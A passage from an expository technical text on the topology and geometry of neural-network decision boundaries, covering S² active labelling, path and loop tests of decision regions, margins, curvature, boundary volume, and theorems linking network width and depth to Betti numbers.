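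The first term covers the random queries. Deleting all the cut edges would split the graph into components, each with a single label, and β is the fraction of the points in the smallest one. S² needs a label from every component to be sure of finding every cut edge. For δ = 0.05, the term is 57 if the smallest component holds 10% of the points, and 824 if it holds 1%. If it holds two points out of 2,000, the term exceeds 10,000, more than the number of points. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a tiny cluster of one class surrounded by the other, and 300 random labels have only about a 28% chance of including at least one of the two points.

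The second term bounds the number of queries used for bisection. Every border point lies within w + γ of the boundary, where w is the greatest distance from the boundary at which the classes overlap and γ is the radius of the graph. N is the number of balls of radius w + γ needed to cover the boundary, and h is an upper limit on the probability that a random point falls in any one of them. Li and colleagues assume that N·h is at least the fraction of the data within w + γ of the boundary, so n·N·h is at least the number of border points. The last factor, ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1, is enough queries to find each border point, because no path has more than n points and each query roughly halves the shortest path.

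For 2,000 points, log₂ n is just under 11, so the bound allows 12 queries per border point. It guarantees that the method saves queries only if the band holds less than about one twelfth of the data, or 166 points. Including the random queries lowers this limit slightly.

The number of unlabelled points must also be large. Li and colleagues illustrate their bound with a circular boundary in a square of side 5. If the circle has radius 0.5 and the classes barely overlap, their conditions require well over 100,000 unlabelled points. The band holds about 2% of these, and at around 20 queries each, the bound is about 40% of the labels needed to label every point. For a circle of radius 0.1, the bound falls to about 2%, but the number of unlabelled points needed rises above three million. Active learning reduces the number of labels, but samples must still be dense near the boundary.

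The reviewer who found the gap in the proof, discussed earlier, also noted that the theorem joins points within a fixed distance, whereas the program uses the locally scaled rule.

### Why the search usually costs less

The figure of 12 queries treats every border point as if S² had to find it from scratch. Dasarathy and colleagues have a sharper bound that takes account of unzipping. Group the cut edges according to which two components they separate, and let m be the number of groups. Suppose that, within each group, one can get from any cut edge to any other in a series of steps, each along a path of at most κ edges. (This κ is unrelated to the multiplier in the locally scaled complex.) The bisections then need at most

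m(⌈log₂ n⌉ − ⌈log₂ κ⌉) + b(⌈log₂ κ⌉ + 1)

labels, where b is the number of border points. On a square grid, κ = 3, because the next cut edge lies on a path of three edges between the ends of the last one. For 2,000 points, each border point then costs 3 queries instead of 12, plus 9 for each group, so a saving is guaranteed if somewhat less than a third of the points are border points. For neighbour graphs built from real data, however, κ is unknown until the labels are.

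Dasarathy and colleagues also measured how many labels S² used to find every border point. The last column gives averages over ten runs.

| Data | Points | Border points | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 grid | 225 | 68 | 88.8 |
| Handwritten 1s and 2s | 400 | 92 | 96.4 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 400 | 290 | 290.6 |
| Congressional voting records | 380 | 234 | 235.8 |

Except on the grid, S² used barely more labels than there were border points. For the 1s and 2s, the simpler bound would allow ten queries for each of 92 border points, or 920 labels for 400 images, yet S² needed only 24% of the labels. The bound can therefore fail to guarantee a saving even when the actual saving is large. In practice, the number of border points limits the saving, since S² has to label all of them. On the 4s and 9s, which look more alike, it needed 73% of the labels.

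High dimension also limits the benefit of choosing which points to label. Under assumptions that include evenly spread data, Dasarathy and colleagues show that the extra error of a classifier trained on n labels can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)) with active learning, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with n^(−1/d) when the labeled points are chosen at random. If we ignore constants and logarithms, reducing this error to 0.1 takes 10 labels instead of 100 in the plane, and 10^783 instead of 10^784 in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. These rates are for prediction error, but the number of samples needed to cover a (d − 1)-dimensional boundary grows with dimension in the same way.

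### Tests on circles, banknotes and images

Li and colleagues first tested their method on 2,000 points in the plane, with a decision boundary made of two separate circles. They compared it with random labelling, keeping everything else the same. They measured error as the bottleneck distance from the persistence diagram for loops computed from all 2,000 labels. This distance is the length of the longest move when each point of one diagram is paired with a point of the other or with the diagonal, using the pairing that makes the longest move as short as possible. A distance of zero means the diagrams are identical.

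The bottleneck distance fell faster with S² than with random labelling, and S² reproduced the reference diagram exactly with half the labels. But Li and colleagues set the graph's radius to 0.65 by assuming full knowledge of the true boundary. Someone who still has to collect labels doesn't have this knowledge, so the result shows what the method can do with a well-chosen graph.

The tests on real data used graphs of 3, 5 or 7 nearest neighbours, which require no radius. The Banknote dataset has 1,372 examples in two classes, each described by four numbers, and Li and colleagues drew labels from the 1,272 examples they had not used to train classifiers. The other two tests each used 2,000 images, one of the digits 1 and 8 from MNIST and the other of automobiles and ships from CIFAR-10. With half the labels, S² gave loop counts closer to the full-data count than random labelling did on all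 three datasets. S² also gave a smaller bottleneck distance when few labels had been collected, but this advantage gradually faded as more were added. These tests again used the diagram from all the labels as the reference, so they show that fewer labels can give much the same estimate, but not that the estimate matches the true boundary.

The advantage must eventually disappear, because both methods end with the same labelled dataset and so the same diagram. It can disappear much earlier if S² finds all the cut edges, because S² then queries at random. Li and colleagues, who used the diagrams to choose among trained classifiers, give another reason those choices can become unstable as queries increase: S² quickly runs out of informative examples and starts to query noisy ones.

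### When S² queries noise

Suppose a point deep inside the red class has been mislabelled blue. Every edge from it to a red neighbour becomes a cut edge, so S² requests labels for those neighbours as if they lay on the boundary. The newly labelled points can then form a long-lasting false piece like the one in the previous section. Random labelling does not tend to gather labels around a mistake in this way.

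Overlapping classes cause a similar problem on a larger scale. Where red and blue labels are mixed, most edges are cut edges, so S² labels nearly every point in the area without locating the boundary more precisely. In *SUPClust*, Ono, Aczel and colleagues (2024) choose points near class boundaries to train neural networks, and they also caution that real data often contain outliers and that the boundary is not always clear-cut.

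Dasarathy and colleagues analyse S² assuming every label is correct, and suggest requesting each label several times and taking a majority vote if labels may be wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability p, their formula gives log(n/η)/(2(½ − p)²) answers per query, where η is the permitted chance that any of the n majority votes is wrong. For 2,000 points, p = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that is 34 answers. Voting also relies on independent errors, so it does not help if an ambiguous image misleads everyone in the same way. *Active learning in the geometric block model* (2019) cites an extension of S² to a more realistic model of noisy answers.

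Besides making the choice of classifier unstable, noise can produce a run of new cut edges during the search that all meet at a single point whose other neighbours have the opposite label. It can also add a feature to the diagram that depends on one or two labels, while the larger features stay the same. Either sign could also come from a true island, so it is sensible to have those one or two points labelled again before going further. If the second labels often disagree with the first along the whole border, the classes probably overlap there, and more queries will mostly produce more of the same disagreement.

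If a long run of random queries finds no new cut edge, S² has probably found most of the boundary it can reach. Dasarathy and colleagues suggest setting aside a random subset of labelled points and stopping when the predictions for them are accurate enough.

### When active labelling is worthwhile

Active labelling is most useful when unlabelled points are plentiful, labels are expensive but reliable, and few edges join points with opposite labels (cut edges). A small pilot can check the last condition. In the graphs of handwritten digits, which have about 3,000 edges each, roughly 3% of edges are cut edges for the 1s and 2s, and 15% for the 4s and 9s. Labelling both ends of 50 random edges would reveal, on average, one or two cut edges in the first graph and seven or eight in the second. If the share is much larger than in either graph, S² will have to label most of the points anyway, and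 random labelling is simpler.

Labels from a trained network usually require only computation, so there is little reason to limit their number. An exception is someone else's network that answers only a limited number of queries. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker could use their method to learn about such a network's boundary from fewer queries, and then design better adversarial attacks. They suggest preventing users from making too many successive queries close to the boundary. However, S² can only choose among the points it starts with, so with ordinary images it has the blind spots described in the previous section.

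## Examining the boundary of a trained network directly

Because a trained network can label any input, researchers can construct points wherever they need them instead of choosing from a fixed sample. Some have used these points to build paths and surfaces inside a decision region to test it for separate pieces and holes. Others have measured how far the boundary is from an input, how sharply it bends and how much of it there is.

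### Joining two inputs by a path

Fawzi and colleagues asked whether a deep network gives each label one large region or many scattered fragments. Their algorithm tries to join two inputs that have the same label by a path along which the label never changes:

1. Take the midpoint of the two inputs.
2. If the midpoint has a different label, make the smallest change to it that restores the right one.
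3. Sample points along the straight segments from the midpoint to each input.
4. If any of these points has the wrong label, repeat the procedure on each segment.

For example, suppose the label "cat" covers the whole plane except a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the two points to connect are (−2, 0.5) and (2, 0.5). Their midpoint, (0, 0.5), lies inside the disc. The nearest point outside is just past (0, 1), but segments from there to the two points would still cross the disc. Moving the midpoint a little further, to (0, 1.1), keeps both segments more than 1.05 from the origin, so they form a path that stays within the "cat" region.

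Step 2 is an adversarial attack, because it looks for the smallest change that gives an input a chosen label. The more vulnerable a network is to such attacks, the shorter the detours on these paths can be.

Fawzi and colleagues tested CaffeNet, an early deep network for classifying ImageNet pictures, on three kinds of image pairs. The first kind was two ordinary images with the same predicted label. The second was an ordinary image and an image of something else, adversarially altered to get the same label. The third was an ordinary image and random noise, also altered to get the same label. They tried 1,000 pairs of each kind and found a path between the two images every time.

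The second kind of pair is the most relevant to the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. If just 0.3% of these adversarial images had been in pockets cut off from the rest of their label's region, 1,000 independent pairs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The algorithm has no stopping rule, so for such a pair it would have kept halving a segment across the gap forever, unless the gap was narrow enough to fall between the sampled points. The result applies only to adversarial images of the kind this attack produces, and a different search could lead to other parts of the input space.

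The regions are connected but not convex, so a straight line between two points in the same region can leave it. When Fawzi and colleagues mixed two random images with the same label, the mixture kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. In one of their illustrations, the straight line between two images in the same region passes through four other regions, but a slightly bent path stays inside.

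### Filling a loop

A region can be in one piece and still have a hole. In the disc example, the algorithm can also join (−2, −0.5) to (2, −0.5) by a path below the disc. The upper and lower paths, joined by two vertical segments, form a loop around the disc. Every point of the loop has the label "cat", but any surface that fills the loop must cover the disc.

Swaminathan and Akgün test for this kind of hole by trying to fill loops with surfaces. If every loop in a connected region can shrink to a point inside it, the region is simply connected and its β1 is 0. Their procedure works as follows:

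1. Choose four images with the same predicted label and join them in a cycle, using the path-finding algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues. These four paths stay fixed.
2. Stretch a single four-sided patch between the images. If the images are x₀₀, x₁₀, x₀₁ and x₁₁, the patch consists of the mixtures (1−u)(1−v)x₀₀ + u(1−v)x₁₀ + (1−u)v·x₀₁ + uv·x₁₁, with u and v between 0 and 1.
3. Check the labels on a grid of points in the patch, and accept the patch if they are all right.
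4. Otherwise, split the patch into four. Take new corners on the loop from the fixed paths, and place the others at the averages of existing corners.
5. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, move it into the right region by a short adversarial step.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each smaller patch. Accept a patch without checking its interior once its corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of one another.

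A distance of one grey level means changing every colour channel of every pixel by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The procedure allows at most 14 rounds of splitting. If any patch is still too large and still contains a wrong label after that, Swaminathan and Akgün count the loop as unresolved.

A hole should stop the procedure because step 5 pushes corners out of the hole towards opposite sides. Some patch always stretches across the hole, and further splitting cannot make that patch smaller than the hole allows. Swaminathan and Akgün confirmed this with the ring-shaped control region described in the first section. For a hole with a radius of 12 grey levels, 14,732 patches were still unacceptable after 14 rounds. The loop also remained unresolved at radii of 4, 1 and 0.5, but the procedure wrongly accepted it at 0.25 and below. A patch across a hole of radius 0.25 can measure as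 little as half a grey level, which is small enough to pass on size alone.

### Results for trained and untrained networks

Swaminathan and Akgün tested six pretrained ImageNet classifiers, with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels. They filled all 6,000 loops, and none needed more than ten rounds of splitting. Each loop has four sides, so the tests also required 24,000 paths through the networks' regions, which extends the earlier result about paths to more recent networks.

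| Classifier | Loops filled | Filled by a single patch | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The three newer designs, at the bottom of the table, needed far fewer patches. The difference may not come from their regions, because each classifier had its own images and pixel scaling. The number of patches also depends on small details of the loop. When Swaminathan and Akgün joined the same four images in a different order, about one label in five switched between needing one patch and needing more than one.

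They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An untrained network tends to give nearly every image the same label, so they adjusted each score by subtracting its average over the test images. They filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted untrained ones. On average, 82% of the first patch already had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the untrained ones.

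The 643 unresolved loops may go around holes, or filling them may require finer patches than the limit of 14 rounds allows. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the subtraction changes the untrained networks' decision regions. The typical number of patches rose and fell with no steady trend between the first and thirtieth epochs, while test accuracy increased from about 25% to 68%.

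### Holes that the test can miss

A filled loop shows that there is no obstacle inside that loop, but it provides little information about the rest of the region. In the control region, which has β1 = 1, Swaminathan and Akgün also drew a loop that did not go around the hole, and a single patch filled it. To show that a region has no such hole, one would have to test loops around every place where a hole might be.

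The ImageNet experiment tests only one main loop per label in each classifier, and the loop's sides connect four images along paths that are often nearly straight. The CIFAR-100 experiment tests ten loops per label, but they all use the same six images. All these loops would still be easy to fill if a tunnel lay far from the test images or passed beside them.

Resolution is another limit. Swaminathan and Akgün relabelled 8,450 points on two finished surfaces and found six with the wrong label, all in patches accepted on size alone. When they filled the same 112 loops with thresholds from one grey level down to an eighth of a level, the mean number of patches rose from 820 to 29,514. The procedure splits patches only where it finds a wrong label, so at the stricter thresholds it found wrong labels that it had missed at the looser ones.

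These errors seem shallow. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined closely, no repair moved a corner by more than 0.05 grey levels. But 13 of 588 attempts at thresholds other than half a grey level ended because the procedure could not restore the right label to a corner.

The figure of 6,000 out of 6,000 includes 61 runs that originally produced no result, either because an image was invalid or because the output was missing. None of them had failed while filling a loop. Swaminathan and Akgün completed these runs later, using substitute images in 37 cases, so 37 of the final loops are not the ones originally chosen.

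The paths and surfaces may also pass through arrays with pixel values below 0 or above 255, which no image file can contain. A region that is connected and simply connected among all arrays may have several pieces or holes when restricted to valid images. An attacker who can only submit valid images is limited to this smaller space.

Finally, filling loops does not detect higher-dimensional holes, such as the one a ball-shaped pocket labelled "dog" would leave in the "cat" region. Path-finding might detect the pocket as a separate piece of the "dog" region, but only if one of the chosen "dog" inputs lay inside it.

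### The distance to the boundary in many directions

An input's margin does not show whether the boundary is close in only one direction or in many. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined this with 100 CIFAR-10 images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions.

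Two of Paiton and colleagues' networks are ResNet-50s, only one of which received adversarial training. The table, calculated from the accuracies they report, gives the share of images for which the boundary lay within a given distance in the first and tenth directions. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.25 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about one grey level in each channel.

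| Distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

In the ordinary network, nearly every image is within 0.25 of the boundary, and most are still within 0.25 of it in the tenth direction. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times further away but reduces accuracy on unaltered images from 95.25% to 90.83%. The training used adversarial perturbations of size up to 0.5, but 28% of the images are still within 0.5 of the boundary afterwards.

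Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image, which also shows that the boundary bends. If every pair of scores tied along a flat surface, a classifier with ten labels would have at most nine flat boundaries around an image. An exact search could then find at most nine directions, because any direction perpendicular to those would run parallel to all nine boundaries.

Paiton and colleagues then tested directions between these 50 by choosing random combinations and finding where each one crossed the boundary. With a single flat boundary, half of these directions would lead away from it, and the rest would typically cross it at about ten times the shortest distance. Instead, the distance usually increased slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. For one image, the average distance in all 50 dimensions was only 0.093. They conclude that adversarial examples occupy large, continuous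 parts of the input space, which conflicts with explanations based on isolated pockets or sharp spikes.

This average leaves out some directions because Paiton and colleagues measured distances only where the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values. In the ordinary network, this could exclude up to 60% of the directions. The boundary is probably furthest away in those directions, so the average for all directions would be higher. The 50 dimensions are also less than 2% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

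The pattern was less clear for MNIST digits. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. In the ordinary MNIST network, about 90% of random directions in six-dimensional subspaces reached the boundary only outside the valid range of pixel values. Many pixels in these images are completely black or white, which leaves them less room to change.

Adversarial training also generally increased the variety of other labels around each image in the ResNet-50 networks. In a larger network, the variety increased for only six of the ten classes, so this effect seems to vary more between networks than the change in distance does.

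### Curvature

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, and a straight line has curvature 0. In d dimensions, each point of a smooth boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. Let F be the difference between two labels' scores, so that the boundary between them is where F = 0. Fawzi and colleagues use the formula

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖²‖∇F‖)

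for the curvature in a direction v along the boundary, where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. For example, the boundary where F = ‖x‖² − r² equals 0 is a sphere of radius r. There, H is twice the identity matrix and the gradient has length 2r, so the formula gives 2/(2r) = 1/r in every direction, as it should.

Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of two CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries at the boundary points closest to 1,000 images. The boundary was nearly flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Different images largely shared these curved directions. When the researchers identified the directions using 100 training images, the boundary also curved strongly in those directions near images they had not used.

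They then measured how much of the length of various changes to an image lies along the 200 most curved directions. A random change has about √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.25 of its length in any given 200 of the 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial changes had 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other, so the networks are most vulnerable in the curved directions. The difference between two random images had only about 0.1. This helps explain why a straight path between two images with the same label often stays in one region, even though a much shorter step in another direction would leave it.

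There is some doubt about the curvature values. Fawzi and colleagues compute all the principal curvatures at once, using the matrix P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ to remove the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This works only if the gradient has length 1, and their preprint does not mention first dividing the gradient by its length. Paiton and colleagues tested a formula of the same form on spheres and found large errors.

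They also criticise a version that does divide by the length, but this criticism seems mistaken. In all nine of their tests on spheres, that version's average error is exactly 1/r divided by the number of dimensions, which is the error given by a complete list of correct curvatures plus a single zero for the perpendicular direction. Fawzi and colleagues count only the nonzero values, so the extra zero would not affect their count. It remains uncertain whether their computation included the division.

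Paiton and colleagues used their own formula to measure curvature for 50 images, in ten directions per image, after replacing the ReLU units with smooth ones so that second derivatives exist everywhere. They found that the boundary between an image and its adversarial examples is more curved than the boundary between two ordinary images. Adversarial training made both flatter, and the difference from ordinary training was larger in the adversarial directions than in random ones.

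Both papers report that curvature near ordinary images is more often negative than positive, an asymmetry that Fawzi and colleagues also used to detect adversarial images. But negative curvature may not mean the same thing in both papers. A boundary that wraps around the image like a sphere has negative curvature under the formula above, with F positive on the image's side, but positive curvature under the convention Paiton and colleagues describe. Either the two results disagree about the boundary's shape, or one of the papers misdescribes its convention.

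### Noise and volume

A boundary can come very close to an image and still leave most nearby points with the same label as the image. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, therefore measure how robust an image's label is to random noise. They add Gaussian noise to every pixel and find the largest standard deviation up to which the label stays the same at least 70% of the time. They call this value the image's persistence, which is unrelated to persistent homology.

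If the boundary is flat and the margin is m, random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9m in each dimension leaves the label unchanged in 70% of cases, whatever the number of dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, the total length of this noise is typically about 106m, more than 100 times the length of the shortest adversarial change. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples, even when the boundary is large and close. A thin spike of another label's region extending towards the image would greatly reduce the margin but have almost no effect on the tolerance to noise.

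Bell and colleagues found that, for large networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial examples tolerate significantly less noise than natural images. Part of this difference probably arises because an attack that stops just past the boundary leaves the altered image close to it. They also followed straight lines from natural images to adversarial ones and measured the angles at which the lines crossed the boundary. They conclude that the large number of dimensions is not the only reason for the networks' vulnerability.

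To measure how much boundary there is, *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* uses a thin tube around it, as described earlier. Hermann Weyl published a formula for the volume of such a tube in 1939. For a tube that extends a small distance ε to each side of a smooth boundary, the formula begins

V(ε) = 2ε · (volume of the boundary) + terms in ε³ and higher powers.

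For example, the points within ε of a circle of radius 1 form a ring of area 4πε, which is 2ε times the circle's length of 2π.

To estimate the tube's volume, a program draws random points from a chosen part of the input space and runs a quick adversarial attack on each. The share of points whose label the attack changes within distance ε gives the volume. With 100,000 points, the chance that random sampling alone makes this share wrong by more than 0.01 is about two in a billion, regardless of dimension. The estimate can still be too low, because the attack sometimes misses a boundary that is within ε.

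The study trained networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training. For convolutional networks, the boundary's volume near the training data was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy, but its volume between the classes generally rose with the dropout rate. For networks without convolutional layers, the relationship differed between datasets and between training methods.

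The abstract's claim that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is stronger than these results support. The experiments compare volume with accuracy on ordinary test images, so they do not show whether a smaller boundary makes a network harder to attack.

### Exact computation for small networks

For a small enough ReLU network, one can compute the whole decision boundary exactly. Each hidden unit either passes on its value or outputs zero. In any region of the input space where no unit switches between the two, the scores are linear functions of the input, so the boundary there is flat. An algorithm can list these regions, find any flat piece of boundary in each, record how the pieces join, and compute the Betti numbers with linear algebra.

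One example is a network with inputs x and y and four hidden units that compute max(x, 0), max(−x, 0), max(y, 0) and max(−y, 0). The network adds their outputs and subtracts 1 to get the score |x| + |y| − 1. The units divide the plane into four quadrants, and the boundary is a straight segment in each. The segments join at four corners to form a diamond, so β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. This calculation requires no sampling, choice of scale or assumption about how sharply the boundary bends.

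A boundary can have too many pieces to list even when its topology is simple. A similar network for 784 inputs needs only 1,568 hidden units, and its boundary is topologically a sphere. But the boundary has one flat piece in each of 2^784 parts of the input space, so a program that lists every piece could never finish.

More generally, m hidden units in a single layer divide a space of d inputs into at most

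C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

parts, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. With 20 units, this is 211 parts for two inputs and 6,196 for four. The fully connected MNIST networks in the volume study have one hidden layer of 100 units and 784 inputs. If no unit's weights are a combination of the others', all 2^100 combinations of active and inactive units occur, which is more than 10^30 parts. Additional layers divide these parts further.

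This is why exact results exist mainly for networks with very few inputs, such as the untrained ones in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, which had as few as two inputs. For larger networks, one can restrict the computation to a plane through the input space. SplineCam (2023) does this for planes the user chooses, but as Paiton and colleagues point out, such methods show only one or two dimensions of the boundary at a time.

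The topology of a slice can also differ from that of the whole region. A plane that cuts across both arms of a U-shaped region shows two pieces, although the region has only one. A slice through a hollow ball can miss the cavity. An exact picture of one plane therefore cannot give the Betti numbers of the full boundary.

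## Choosing an architecture from the topology of the data

Someone designing a neural network has to choose its depth, which is the number of layers, and the width of each layer, which is the number of units in it. The usual way is to train several candidates and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Some researchers have proposed counting the pieces and holes of the data first and using these counts to rule out networks that are too small. (Choosing among networks that someone has already trained is a different problem, which the next section covers.)

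William Guss and Ruslan Salakhutdinov prove the principle behind this idea in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*. If no choice of weights gives an architecture a decision region with the same homology as the class it should recognise, then every network with that architecture misclassifies some points. This follows because a network that made no mistakes would have a decision region identical to the class, and therefore with the same homology.

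The theorem assumes that the two classes together fill the input space. Real classes leave gaps, so a decision region can be simpler than its class. If red inputs form a ring and no blue inputs lie in the middle, a network can label the whole disc red without making a mistake. Guss and Salakhutdinov accept that the boundary may be simple even when the classes are complex.

The theorem also sets no minimum on the number of misclassified points. If the blue class has two pieces and a network joins them by a corridor, it misclassifies only the red inputs inside the corridor, which can be extremely thin.

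### Minimum widths

Some restrictions on decision regions depend only on layer width. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) gives conditions under which every decision region is connected. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) gives conditions under which every connected component of every region is unbounded. In the table, d is the number of inputs, and full rank means that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the weights of other units in its layer.

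| Theorem | Widths | Other conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, any depth | First hidden layer at most d, no later hidden layer wider than the one before | Full rank; continuous, strictly increasing activation that takes every real value | Each region is one piece |
| Nguyen and colleagues, one hidden layer | Hidden layer at most d | Full rank; any continuous, strictly increasing activation | Each region is one piece |
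| Beise and colleagues | No layer, including the output, wider than d | ReLU, or any continuous, strictly monotonic activation | Each piece is unbounded |

The first theorem covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive factor instead of replacing them with zero. The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer, where the possible outputs that give a particular label form an intersection of half-spaces. This set is convex and therefore connected. Undoing the activation keeps it connected because the activation has a continuous inverse. Undoing the weights extends the set along any directions that don't affect the layer's output, which also keeps it connected. Repeating these two steps for each layer shows that the inputs given that label form a connected set.

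Nguyen and colleagues show that the conditions matter with two examples. The first is a leaky ReLU network on the plane that narrows to one unit and then widens to two. One label's region consists of the half-planes x + y > 2 and x + y < −4, which do not touch. The second network uses ordinary ReLU but meets the other conditions, with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. One label's region contains (0, 0) and (0, 5) but no point with y between 1 and 4, so it is in two pieces.

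Beise and colleagues cover ReLU, but their conclusion is weaker because it allows a region to have several pieces. Their result implies that a network with no layer wider than d cannot give one label to a disc and another to everything around it, because enclosing a point with flat surfaces takes at least d + 1 of them, such as the three sides of a triangle in the plane. The output layer counts towards the width because a linear classifier with four labels can enclose one of them in a triangle in the plane.

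These theorems apply to some networks that people actually train. The fully connected MNIST networks in the boundary volume study described earlier have 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, so none of their regions can have an enclosed, ball-shaped piece. But a region that extends to infinity may still appear as several pieces within the valid range of pixel values, and Beise and colleagues give an example in a square. The theorems often do not apply to convolutional networks because their layers are too wide. For example, a layer that computes 64 values at each pixel of a colour image is more than 21 times as wide as the input.

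One extra hidden unit can be enough to separate a region into pieces. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on points in the plane whose blue class has several pieces. The blue region was connected when the network had two hidden units, as the theorem requires, but training with three produced separate pieces.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a network can fit its training data when its regions have the wrong topology. They rotated a single image of the digit 1 to make 2,000 training images for each of two classes, red and blue. Red images were rotated by −5° to 5°, and blue images by −20° to −15° or 15° to 20°. A leaky ReLU network with 784 hidden units classified every training image correctly, although by the theorem, its blue region must be connected. They found a path from one group of blue images to the other through a slightly altered red image. The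 network labelled every image they checked along this path blue, with high confidence.

They suggest that such paths could make narrow networks easier to attack, a claim considered later. For choosing an architecture, the experiment means that low error on the training data, or even on similar test images, does not show that a network has the right number of pieces.

### Betti numbers and depth

The width theorems only distinguish one piece from several, or bounded pieces from unbounded ones. Bianchini and Scarselli (2014), in *On the complexity of neural network classifiers*, studied the more general question of how many holes a network's regions can have. They derived upper and lower bounds on the sum of a region's Betti numbers for networks with sigmoidal (S-shaped) activations, and found an exponential gap between deep networks and networks with one hidden layer. However, this sum is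 the same for 30 separate discs as for one disc with 29 holes.

Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, derive bounds for each Betti number separately. Consider a ReLU network with d inputs, L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, and one score as its output. The region where the score is zero or less has at most

β0 ≤ Σ C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) ⋯ C(n_L, j_L)

pieces, where the sum covers all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L for which each j_ℓ lies between 0 and the smallest of d, n₁ − j₁, …, n_{ℓ−1} − j_{ℓ−1}. As before, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n. The sum is an upper bound on the number of parts of the input space in which the score is a linear function. In each part, the points with a score of zero or less form a convex set, so each part contributes at most one piece.

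For a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of four units, j₁ and j₂ each run from 0 to 2, so the bound is (1 + 4 + 6)² = 121 pieces.

Ergen and Grillo also construct networks whose regions have many pieces and loops. Each hidden layer except the last folds a square of the input space so that many small squares land exactly on top of one another. The last hidden layer forms a pattern of rings on the folded square. The pattern appears in every small square, like holes cut through folded paper.

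With two inputs, the construction needs at least four units in each hidden layer. Let M be the product of 2⌊n_ℓ/4⌋ over all hidden layers except the last, and let w = n_L − 2, with w even. Within the unit square, the region has

- (M/2)(M/2 + 1)(w/2) pieces, and
- (M/2)(M/2 − 1)(w/2) loops.

These formulas follow the propositions behind the published theorem because the indices in the theorem itself are off by one. For the network with two layers of four units, M = 2 and w = 2, so the formulas give two pieces and no loops. The maximum number of pieces for this architecture is therefore between 2 and 121.

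The effect of depth is much clearer in larger networks. With two inputs, 40 hidden units in a single layer allow at most 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 pieces. In ten layers of four, M = 2⁹ = 512, so the construction gives 256 × 257 = 65,792 pieces. Ergen and Grillo prove that two hidden layers are enough to reach any chosen Betti numbers if width is unlimited. But if the depth is fixed, each Betti number can grow only polynomially with the width.

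For image classifiers, the upper bound is too large to rule anything out. It is 2^100 pieces for the MNIST networks with 100 hidden units, far more than MNIST's 70,000 images could form. The construction also helps little at this scale, because with 784 inputs it needs at least 1,568 units in each hidden layer.

### Equal Betti numbers, unequal widths

Betti numbers alone cannot determine the required width, which also depends on geometry. *Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset* (Lee, Mammadov and Ye, 2024) shows this with convex polytopes, which are shapes bounded by flat faces, such as polygons in the plane. Every convex polygon has β0 = 1 and β1 = 0. To separate a convex polygon with 100 sides from everything beyond a sufficiently thin margin around it, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units needs at least 50 units, and 100 are enough. For a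 triangle, three are enough.

Lee and colleagues base the widths of a network's layers on a description of the data as a combination of polytopes. They cover one class with polytopes and subtract others where the cover extends into the opposite class. A network with two hidden layers can then classify the data. The first layer needs one unit for each face, and the second needs one for each polytope. For example, a hexagon with a pentagonal hole takes 6 + 5 = 11 units in the first layer and 2 in the second.

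They can write the widths in terms of Betti numbers only by adding a geometric assumption, that the polytopes are disjoint, bounded and of a restricted, prism-like kind. If each has at most m faces, it is enough for the first hidden layer to have

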